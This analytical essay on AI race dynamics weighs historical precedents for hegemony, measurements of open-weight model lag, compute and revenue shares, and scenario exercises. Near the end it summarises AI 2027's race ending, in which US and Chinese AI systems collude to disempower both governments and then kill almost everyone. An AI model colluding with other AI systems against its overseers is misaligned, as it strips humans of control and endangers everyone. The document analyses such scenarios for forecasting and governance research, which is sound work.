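Europe may have escaped domination by a single state because strong states on its edges kept joining the fight against the leading power. Russia did so against Napoleon, and Russia and the US did so against Germany. An AI race has fewer outside powers left to join, since the US and China are already in it. If the leader were a company, though, national governments could still step in. They have armies, courts and control over electricity supplies, most of which they have not used against AI companies.

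A conqueror's skill at winning people over matters too. King's College London's *Anarchy and Empire*, a summary of a paper by Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, contrasts Europe with the Ottoman conquest of the Near East and the Manchu conquest of China. The Ottomans and Manchus adopted familiar symbols of imperial rule and presented themselves differently to each group whose support they wanted, which kept their enemies from uniting. Religious and later national divisions made this harder in Europe. A leading AI company might do something similar by selling each government the services it most needs, so that few want to join a campaign against the company.

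### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the US had atomic weapons. This looked like a decisive strategic advantage, and some people wanted the US to use it as one.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a large stock of bombs. In 1946 he proposed that the US and Britain set up an international government with a monopoly on atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He thought the Soviet government would give in. Like Bostrom in his case for a singleton, Russell argued for accepting one dominant authority early to avoid a worse conflict between several powers later.

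The American government tried to get international control of nuclear technology by consent. In early 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority to run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to rely on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Before presenting the plan to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. He introduced it on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

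In the talks over the Baruch Plan, the US and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to go first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project, while the US would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted existing bombs banned first, which would have left the US relying on the word of a secretive country. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. But support for the idea didn't settle who would go first, and the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

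In 1952 the UN dissolved the commission responsible for the talks, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. This seems reasonable for weapons that a country can hold without using, but it helps less if one successful violation is enough to win, as some of the race models assume.

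Russell's plan had a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the US had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) gives a total of 2 for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but they also rise steeply. The 13 bombs of 1947 could have wrecked several cities, but they could not have disarmed or occupied the Soviet Union, which had just won a war despite losing more than 20 million people, and whose army could have marched into western Europe in reply.

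The American nuclear monopoly was nearly over by the time the stockpile was large. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Spies had helped them build a near copy of the bomb the US dropped on Nagasaki. In terms of the threshold model described earlier, preparing a successful attack would have taken longer than the lead lasted.

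American leaders also had little wish to attack. A preventive war would have killed a huge number of civilians in the Soviet Union, a recent ally. Voters wanted the soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. How much of this restraint would have survived is hard to say if the US had possessed a thousand bombs and a quick, bloodless way to disarm its rival. An AI company or state with a large lead might be able to disarm its rivals that way, perhaps through cyberattacks, so the American example is only weak evidence that it would hold back.

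In the rivalry that followed, each side built enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. Russell had predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single government, but none of these happened. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could work between AI powers much as the threat of retaliation did in that rivalry.

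This balance was expensive and dangerous. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010), and the two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962. But in 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles and their missile defences, which might have tempted one side to strike first. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites these talks as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The agreements did little to shrink the arsenals at first, but by 2009 the American stockpile was 84% below its peak.

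The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because an all-out war would have left few people to study it. The nuclear balance also depended on neither side finding a reliable way to stop or destroy the other's missiles. Engineers worked hard on the problem for forty years without finding one, but AI could do decades of such work in much less time.

### Britain's industrial lead

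Britain's industrial lead lasted far longer than the nuclear monopoly. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain produced about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 20% in 1860, when it had little more than 2% of the world's people. Its share peaked at around 23% in 1880 and had fallen to 14% by 1913, when Germany had 15% and the US 32%.

Britain's lead gave it power over much of the world. Armed steamships helped it defeat China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and by about 1920 its empire covered roughly a quarter of the world's land. But it never dominated the other great powers in the same way. Its army was too small to conquer France or Russia, and it fought Russia in the Crimean War alongside France and the Ottoman Empire. Britain's dominance was temporary compared with that of an immortal AI-backed regime, but it lasted for several generations in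 India.

Copying eroded Britain's lead even though Parliament tried to prevent it. The law banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of its spinning machines and left for America in 1789. Smugglers took other designs to continental Europe. Later, British companies and investors profited from supplying rivals with the rails, machines and loans they needed to catch up. Forethought expects the same commercial temptation to make an AI leader's technology hard to contain.

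Britain's experience fits the view that an economic lead brings dominance over weak societies sooner than over strong ones. A leader in AI might likewise gain control over countries with no AI industry while a few well-equipped rivals resisted. Power would then be multipolar among the leader and its rivals, with all other countries under something like hegemony.

### When competition makes people worse off

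In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how rivalry can do harm. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, an apparently beneficial invention can lower well-being if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

At a workshop in July 2025, MacInnes presented an argument that applies natural selection to institutions (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition spreads the institutions that help a society win, and a technology can change which ones those are. If it gives an advantage to institutions that treat people badly, those institutions will spread, even if the technology itself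 seems harmless.

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The first steps of its argument are close to truisms. The important questions are how often harsh institutions have the advantage and how strong the pressure is, and we can answer them only by looking at cases.

Dafoe discussed several historical cases in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The most persuasive is the spread of farming. Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed lower until the Industrial Revolution. Farmers still displaced most foragers, largely because the same land can feed many more farmers, so farming could spread even if nobody preferred that life. If a valley can support 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers, the foragers will probably lose a fight over it even if each of them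 is healthier and stronger.

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. On Dafoe's account, they brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Other historians think Japan kept more of its firearms than he suggests. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

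The Japanese case is good evidence that competition can take away a society's choice, but weaker evidence that it lowers welfare. Industrialisation eventually made most Japanese people much richer, although it brought conscription and disastrous wars. Japan's long isolation suggests that a society can opt out of competition for centuries if it is far enough away, but distance would give little protection from rivals whose AI systems work over the internet.

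In another of Dafoe's examples, Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local democracy, until wartime pressure made them too costly. It then moved towards a national grid. The people who lost some local control also got cheaper electricity. So of these three cases, only farming clearly supports the claim that competition left most people worse off for a long time.

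Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave a direct rebuttal at the same workshop. According to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. The number of states may be crucial, because two states can watch each other and respond directly to any change, while among many states one defector can start a decline that the others cannot stop. If so, the AI race is hard to classify, since it looks like a contest between two countries but several companies compete within each.

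### When competition leads to better institutions

Competition has also rewarded institutions that most people would want to keep. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign states beat other forms of political organisation partly because they ran their economies more rationally, for example by standardising weights and measures. This made trade easier but also made states better at war. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated, because leaders feared falling behind. Faster adoption was good for people when the technology was a railway or a telephone network, but if a technology is dangerous to adopt quickly, the same fear would be a reason to expect runaway competition.

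The need for soldiers and workers sometimes forced rulers to share power. In February 1918, after more than three years of total war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture by the economist Anton Korinek, offers a broader explanation for why ordinary people gained from industrial growth. For most of history, land was scarce and rulers could easily replace people. The Industrial Revolution made human labour the bottleneck, which made people valuable.

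*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the idea that rulers extract resources from their subjects mainly to pay for wars. It points out that leaders also face competitors at home, so they try to maximise their resources whatever the foreign threat. If this is right, rulers in a world without rival states could still take all they can, and a hegemon would escape the pressure to do so only if it had no internal rivals either.

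### How far the cases apply to AI

The largest difference between these cases and AI is speed. If output grows by 2% a year, a fifty-year lead makes one country only 2.7 times as large as another on the same path, but a six-month lead in AI gives a ratio of 4 if capability doubles every three months. The quickest coalition in the table above took almost four years to form, enough time for fifteen such doublings. Governments can talk to each other faster now, and they have been thinking about AI for years, but they would still have to agree on who the threat is and who should pay. A slower transition would give them more time to do this, which makes it valuable to anyone worried about hegemony, even if nobody uses the extra time for safety research.

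The ability to copy AI models could help either the leader or its rivals. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with good spies, whereas anyone who steals an AI model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips. But the leader can also copy its own model, and a company with a million chips could run a new model on all of them at once. In 1947, by contrast, each additional American bomb required its own supply of uranium or plutonium, and the shortage of these materials did much to keep the American monopoly from becoming dominance.

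Chips may therefore matter more than designs. Slater could reproduce a spinning machine from memory, but an advanced chip depends on a global supply chain that no one could reproduce that way. Controls on chips are thus more likely to last than Britain's controls on machinery were, which makes them more effective against a rival and also strengthens the position of whoever controls the supply.

The choice of cases limits what we can infer from them. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and a war-weary democracy held it. Napoleon and Hitler are famous partly because so many countries had to fight them. Even if each had had a 30% chance of lasting success, both would have failed about half the time. The older empires add to the sample, but their rivals communicated slowly and often knew little about events a few hundred miles away.

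History may be least reliable as a guide to AI where past outcomes depended on human labour. Kaufman and colleagues note that people attached to a local identity resist imperial rule more fiercely, and that empires grow larger and more stable when their rulers find better ways to administer them. The obedient AI officials and soldiers that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be an extreme improvement of this kind, and a hegemon that had them could survive revolts like those that broke earlier empires. Such AI would also end competing states' need for workers and recruits, which once pushed them to treat people better. Forecasts based on history are therefore probably too optimistic about both how soon a hegemony would fall and how well people would live under continued competition.

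## Measurements of the AI industry

Unlike past rivalries, competition in the AI industry is still undecided, so researchers can measure it as it happens. If one company or country were increasing its lead, its rivals would take longer and longer to match its models, and its share of computing power and revenue would grow. The data for 2025 and 2026 only partly fit that pattern.

### How far behind the followers are

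Most published lead times compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The comparison is useful because anyone can test open-weight models and the best of them come from Chinese companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before the release of each model's weights a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Earlier flagship open-weight models were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind, with no steady trend. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind.

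The lag depends on when it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot was 52 days behind on that day and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, so figures taken at launch make followers look closer than they usually are.

Scores move in the same way. On another index, Kimi had 55 points in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and three other leading closed models had 53. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. New closed models had come out in between, though the index's tests also change between versions.

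Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*, including one based on questions about assembling furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen.

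| Tests | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | 3 months (October 2025), 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months (September 2026) |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | 6–7 months (October 2026) |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 6–10 months (most of 2025), 4–7 months (July 2026) |
| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
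| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks probably give the better estimate, because developers can train, intentionally or not, on material that resembles public tests. Comparisons over several years can also mislead, because once every model scores close to 100% on an old test, the gap seems to vanish even if it has grown on harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* tries to avoid this by using different benchmarks for different periods.

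None of the series shows the leaders pulling away quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in mid-2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity gap has stayed broadly the same since July. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month, which is too little to mean much.

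However, all these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. This equals the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level only if the follower keeps to the leader's path and pace. If a closed model made a huge jump tomorrow, the measured lag would not change at first, and would grow only as followers failed to catch up.

The leading developers of closed models are also close to each other. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Astra had 169 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI equates the four-month lag of open-weight models with eight points, so Anthropic's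 five-point lead equals roughly ten weeks. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier models, but one model isn't enough evidence that progress is speeding up.

### How distillation helps followers

Distillation is one reason followers stay close to the leader. A follower sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have spent months on experiments to get its model to solve a certain kind of problem, but the follower gets thousands of worked solutions for the price of the queries, without needing the leader's code or weights.

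People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names two other factors, smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

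In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. Parekh imagines the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If the lead does grow in 2027, it will show that Chinese companies depended on American chips and models, but not how much of that dependence was on distillation, because all three changed at once.

Even with distillation, a follower still needs chips to train its model and run it for customers, and some of what makes the leader's model good never appears in its answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could keep a lead by training directly on feedback from their users. More users bring more feedback and more revenue to invest, so this advantage tends to grow.

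Keeping a model from the public also prevents followers from distilling it, but may not delay them for long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an openly available Chinese model, had strong abilities of the same kind. Its makers probably developed them mostly through their own research or by learning from models released in the meantime.

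GLM-5.3 also shows that a model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In Epoch AI's tests, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A leader trying to disable its rivals would therefore have to expect retaliation. But defenders made thousands of repairs in five months, and a leader could have used the same head start to attack.

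### Who has the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than model quality. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. China is limited mostly by chips, since it has plenty of electricity. Huawei, its leading chip designer, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's chips provide roughly 25 times less computing power in total, and attributes much of the difficulty in catching up to American export controls.

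Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity as equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing data centres, and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would be about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

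But companies can rent chips located in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese companies will rent foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Chinese companies are therefore much less short of chips than a map of chip locations suggests, but they depend on foreign providers that the US government can pressure.

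The American share also overstates any one company's share. If four American companies split the 72% equally, each would have 18%, less than twice China's total. Each company's actual share is hard to calculate because AI companies rent chips from each other and from cloud providers. The figures are better evidence that the US could become a hegemon than that one of its companies could, unless the government combined the companies' chips or one company bought out the others.

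Shares can also change quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between two consecutive quarters of 2026. Across the industry, new capacity is growing by about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If the total grows at the same rate, 60% of all capacity is always less than a year old. A company that has 10% of today's capacity and receives 30% of the next year's additions would end the year with 22% of the total. An existing stock of chips is therefore a weak barrier to rivals, but a company able to reserve most of a year's production could take over the market within that year.

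### Revenue and voting control

Anthropic's revenue, which pays for chips, rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, which lengthened the doubling time from 2.3 months to 5.4.

In the earlier scenario, where one company's revenue reaches $20 trillion within four years, revenue had to double about every four months. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter pace, it would still reach $20 trillion a year in less than four more years. But its growth rate fell by two-thirds in one quarter, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annual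 revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it depends on lenders and suppliers, who can constrain it in a way that nobody could constrain a hegemon.

Whether Anthropic is the largest AI company by revenue depends on how companies count sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI used Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's own method gives about $50 billion. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, so Anthropic is well ahead if each company uses its own method and about level with OpenAI if both use Anthropic's.

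OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier. If Anthropic kept growing while OpenAI did not, that would be better evidence of a leader pulling away than the size of either company. Both are small compared with a large state, since $68 billion is roughly 1% of annual US federal spending.

A company's growth also gives power to whoever controls it. Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), but ordinary shareholders have almost no say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except who fills the majority of board seats.

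The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders can outvote the investors, but they can't choose most of the directors. They keep their votes even if they give away their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. They lose control only if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the rules allow for amendments.

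This arrangement protects Anthropic's stated mission from investors who want faster profits. It also leaves the decisions of a possibly dominant company to the founders and a few trustees. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, so the trust is a check, but only if the trustees learn of a problem and are willing to act against people they know well.

### The Baker-Anthropic exchange

In August 2026, Gavin Baker and Anthropic argued publicly about whether Anthropic's leaders expect such dominance. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called the second-hand remark about a single remaining private company "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim. Baker thanked the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas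 for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. Because the remark is second-hand and disputed, it is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks and even weaker evidence of what will happen.

In his more useful written answer, Amodei argued that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power because training and running the best models takes so much computing power. He wrote that open weights help a little but shift power towards whoever has the most chips. Kahn reports that Amodei considered this very different from a world with only one or a few companies. The figures on computing power support the first part of his argument but don't show where the concentration will stop. Amodei also has a commercial interest in doubting that open-weight rivals are enough of a remedy.

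Two of the three signs of resistance in *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* are well documented, but they came before the podcast. The open-weight campaign began in July. The US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, according to Kahn, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) describes an earlier clash with the Pentagon. The third sign, a price war started by Meta, would be weak evidence of resistance even if the post describes it correctly, because companies cut prices to win customers whether or not they fear a hegemon.

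The restriction on Fable 5 also prompted the British government to assess how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security. The review was under way by August, about two months after the brief interruption, which was quick for a government. The government pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI as protection. Britain was preparing to depend less on the leader, rather than joining others to constrain it.

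### What unreleased models may hide

The race can look close when measured by public models and the US can look far ahead when measured by chips, and these could both be right. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times as many chips, it can run about seven times as many copies. If it is also three months ahead and capability doubles every three months, its advantage in AI labour is about fourteenfold. That advantage would be split among American companies that compete with each other.

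Models that nobody outside a company can use could also mislead both observers. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. In August OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, so its staff had tested it in detail before it appeared on public leaderboards. Mythos Preview was also unavailable to most people, and a method that counts only publicly available models would start measuring from too late a date.

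Followers have unreleased models as well, so hidden models increase the lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer:

true lead = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

The public lead, measured by release dates, matches the true lead only if both sides hold their models equally long before release. If the public lead is three months, but the leader holds its models for four months and the follower for one, the true lead is six months. Chinese companies that need to win customers and attention have good reason to release quickly, so the true American lead is probably longer than the public one, though how much longer is unknown.

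A leading company that keeps its best model secret loses sales, which companies with huge chip bills can't easily afford. This is one reason to expect companies to hold models back only briefly while competition is strong. If a company kept its best model for its own research when it could sell it at a high price, that would be a serious warning sign. It would suggest that the company valued the research more than the revenue, and it would also prevent rivals from distilling the model.

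### Telling early hegemony from lasting competition

| Measurement | Sign of early hegemony | Sign of lasting competition |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Grows with each generation of models | Stays at a few months |
| Holding time | Lengthens at the leader but not at its rivals | Is short or similar everywhere |
| Share of new chips | One company or allied group gets more than half and keeps it | Several companies win large shares |
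| Revenue, with the same accounting | The leader keeps doubling faster than its rivals | The lead changes hands |
| Research gains from the leader's own AI | Each new model arrives sooner than the last | Gains are similar across companies |

Public lag is the easiest of these to track but one of the least informative. In the hyperbolic example earlier, a leader six months ahead had only 1.5 times its rival's capability a year before the singular date. Competitors today would therefore be about as close at the start of a breakout as in a contest that lasts for decades. A growing lag on private tests would be more informative, especially if followers still had access to chips and the leader's public models.

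The most useful measurements are the hardest to obtain. Outsiders can count data centres from satellite images, but they can't see how long a company has been using a model internally or how much of its computing power goes to AI-run research. An auditor could record when each model first did useful research, when it was released and how many chips were assigned to it. With these records from several companies, analysts could calculate how long each company held its models before release and see whether the leader was speeding up. Without them, a government might not learn that a company had a large lead until the company used it.

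## Scenario exercises and probability estimates

No company has yet had a large secret lead in AI, so nobody knows what a company with such a lead would do or how quickly its government would respond. Researchers have explored such situations by writing scenarios, running role-playing games and assigning probabilities to their own judgements. These methods can include factors that the race models mostly leave out, such as spies, elections and accidents, but their results depend heavily on what the people involved already believe.

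### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report from July 2025, set out eight possible futures. These differ in how centralised the development of AGI is and in who gains or loses power as a result. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter about the report, gives three examples:

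- In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the US, and everyone else trails behind.
- In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.
- In "The Corked Bottle", an AI system malfunctions on a large scale, and the world stops several actors from developing AGI.

The New '90s is the closest of these to hegemony, but its name suggests something weaker. In the 1990s the US was much stronger than any other state, yet Russia kept its nuclear weapons, China kept its political system, and the American lead later shrank. Cold War 2 isn't necessarily runaway competition either, since the US and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons.

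The two dimensions are worth considering separately. Centralised development in China would produce a very different outcome from The New '90s, even with the same small number of developers. If decentralisation mainly helps China, an American official who fears Chinese hegemony will oppose it, while one who fears domination by an American company may still want it.

The Corked Bottle shows how rivals might stop without first learning to trust each other. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries pause once they think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, and a visible accident could raise that estimate in every country at once. Maintaining the pause would be harder, because a complete halt can make cheating more valuable than a slowdown would. For example, 100,000 hidden advanced chips would add only 1% to the total if legal projects had ten million, but they would make the hidden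 project the largest in the world if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

If three of eight scenarios ended in American dominance, that wouldn't make its probability three in eight, because the writers chose which futures to include. CFG, a European think tank, chose its AI scenarios both for their plausibility and to provoke thought. In one of them, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent, so it might lead to neither hegemony nor runaway competition. Including that scenario prompts readers to consider a plateau without making one more likely.

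### What players do in an AI race

In a role-playing game, the designers set the starting position and the players decide what happens next. In *Intelligence Rising*, they play the US and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build "radically transformative AI". The game began as free role-play in 2018, and its designers gave it a fixed structure in 2019.

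*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its findings come from the game's three senior facilitators. An outside specialist in expert judgement asked them a structured set of questions about what they had seen, and their answers formed twelve recurring patterns.

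Players' theft of model weights or research secrets from each other was one of the most common events. Players running companies told governments they cared about safety, but often neglected it internally. American companies usually sided with the US government and Chinese companies with China's, so a contest among many players tended to become one between two blocs. Governments were slow to make policy and mostly reacted to what had already happened.

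Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Deception was common even after an agreement to slow down. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Most of the race models leave out this possibility, which could make a small lead dangerous because a rival has a reason to attack a leader who seems about to win.

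The games also produced many multipolar outcomes, because teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Theft is a plausible explanation, since it lets followers catch up, but a game's turn length can also create ties. If each turn represents a year, a team that succeeds in January and one that succeeds in December finish in the same turn. If capability doubled every three months, the January team would be about 13 times as capable by December as when it first succeeded, and might already have won.

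The military endings should also be given less weight. Players who start a war don't have to live with the consequences. A real president would have to expect retaliation, and generals, allies and voters would argue against the war. But players also don't fear losing their country as a president would, and that fear might make real leaders more aggressive than the players.

Players also bring their own expectations to the game. Someone who has read that AI development is an arms race will probably play it as one, and the facilitators noticed that participants knew more about AI risk in later games than in earlier ones. They also found that even Americans had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other, so players may be even less convincing as members of the Chinese leadership.

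Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe the patterns with words such as "often" and "generally". Exact counts would make it easier to compare versions of the game, though they would still describe the behavior of players, not governments. It would be useful to change one rule at a time, for instance by making theft impossible or turns shorter, and see whether the teams still finished together.

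The facilitators became much more worried about a military conflict over AI as they ran the games. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for both democratic and undemocratic governments, as critical to a good outcome. This fits the race models, in which rivals slow down more readily when losing would harm them less. These guarantees are hard to make believable, because a winner strong enough to ignore them might do so.

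### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The best-known written scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. This process led to the "race" ending. The team then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

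In the race ending, as Cotra recounts it, the AI systems of the US and China cooperate to disempower both governments. Competition between the two countries thus leads to hegemony by an AI that neither controls. This AI, called Consensus-1, then covers much of the Earth with factories, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The slowdown ending also concentrates power, but in human hands. Competition slows partly because the US government pools the computing power of the leading American companies in OpenBrain, which gives the company enough of a lead to spend time on safety. A small committee of officials and company leaders then oversees a superintelligence that follows human orders. Most people live well, but they depend on the committee's goodwill.

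Neither ending has several human powers competing indefinitely. This doesn't show that lasting competition is unlikely, because one ending is a single team's best guess and the other is an attempt at a happier outcome. A detailed story is also much less likely than any of its steps. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they depict only one of many possible futures. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

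In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, one member of the team wrote an earlier scenario that anticipated wide-ranging American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. This good record is a reason to take his forecasts of technology and policy seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether American and Chinese AI systems would join forces, or who would sit on a committee overseeing a superintelligence, because nothing like either has happened yet.

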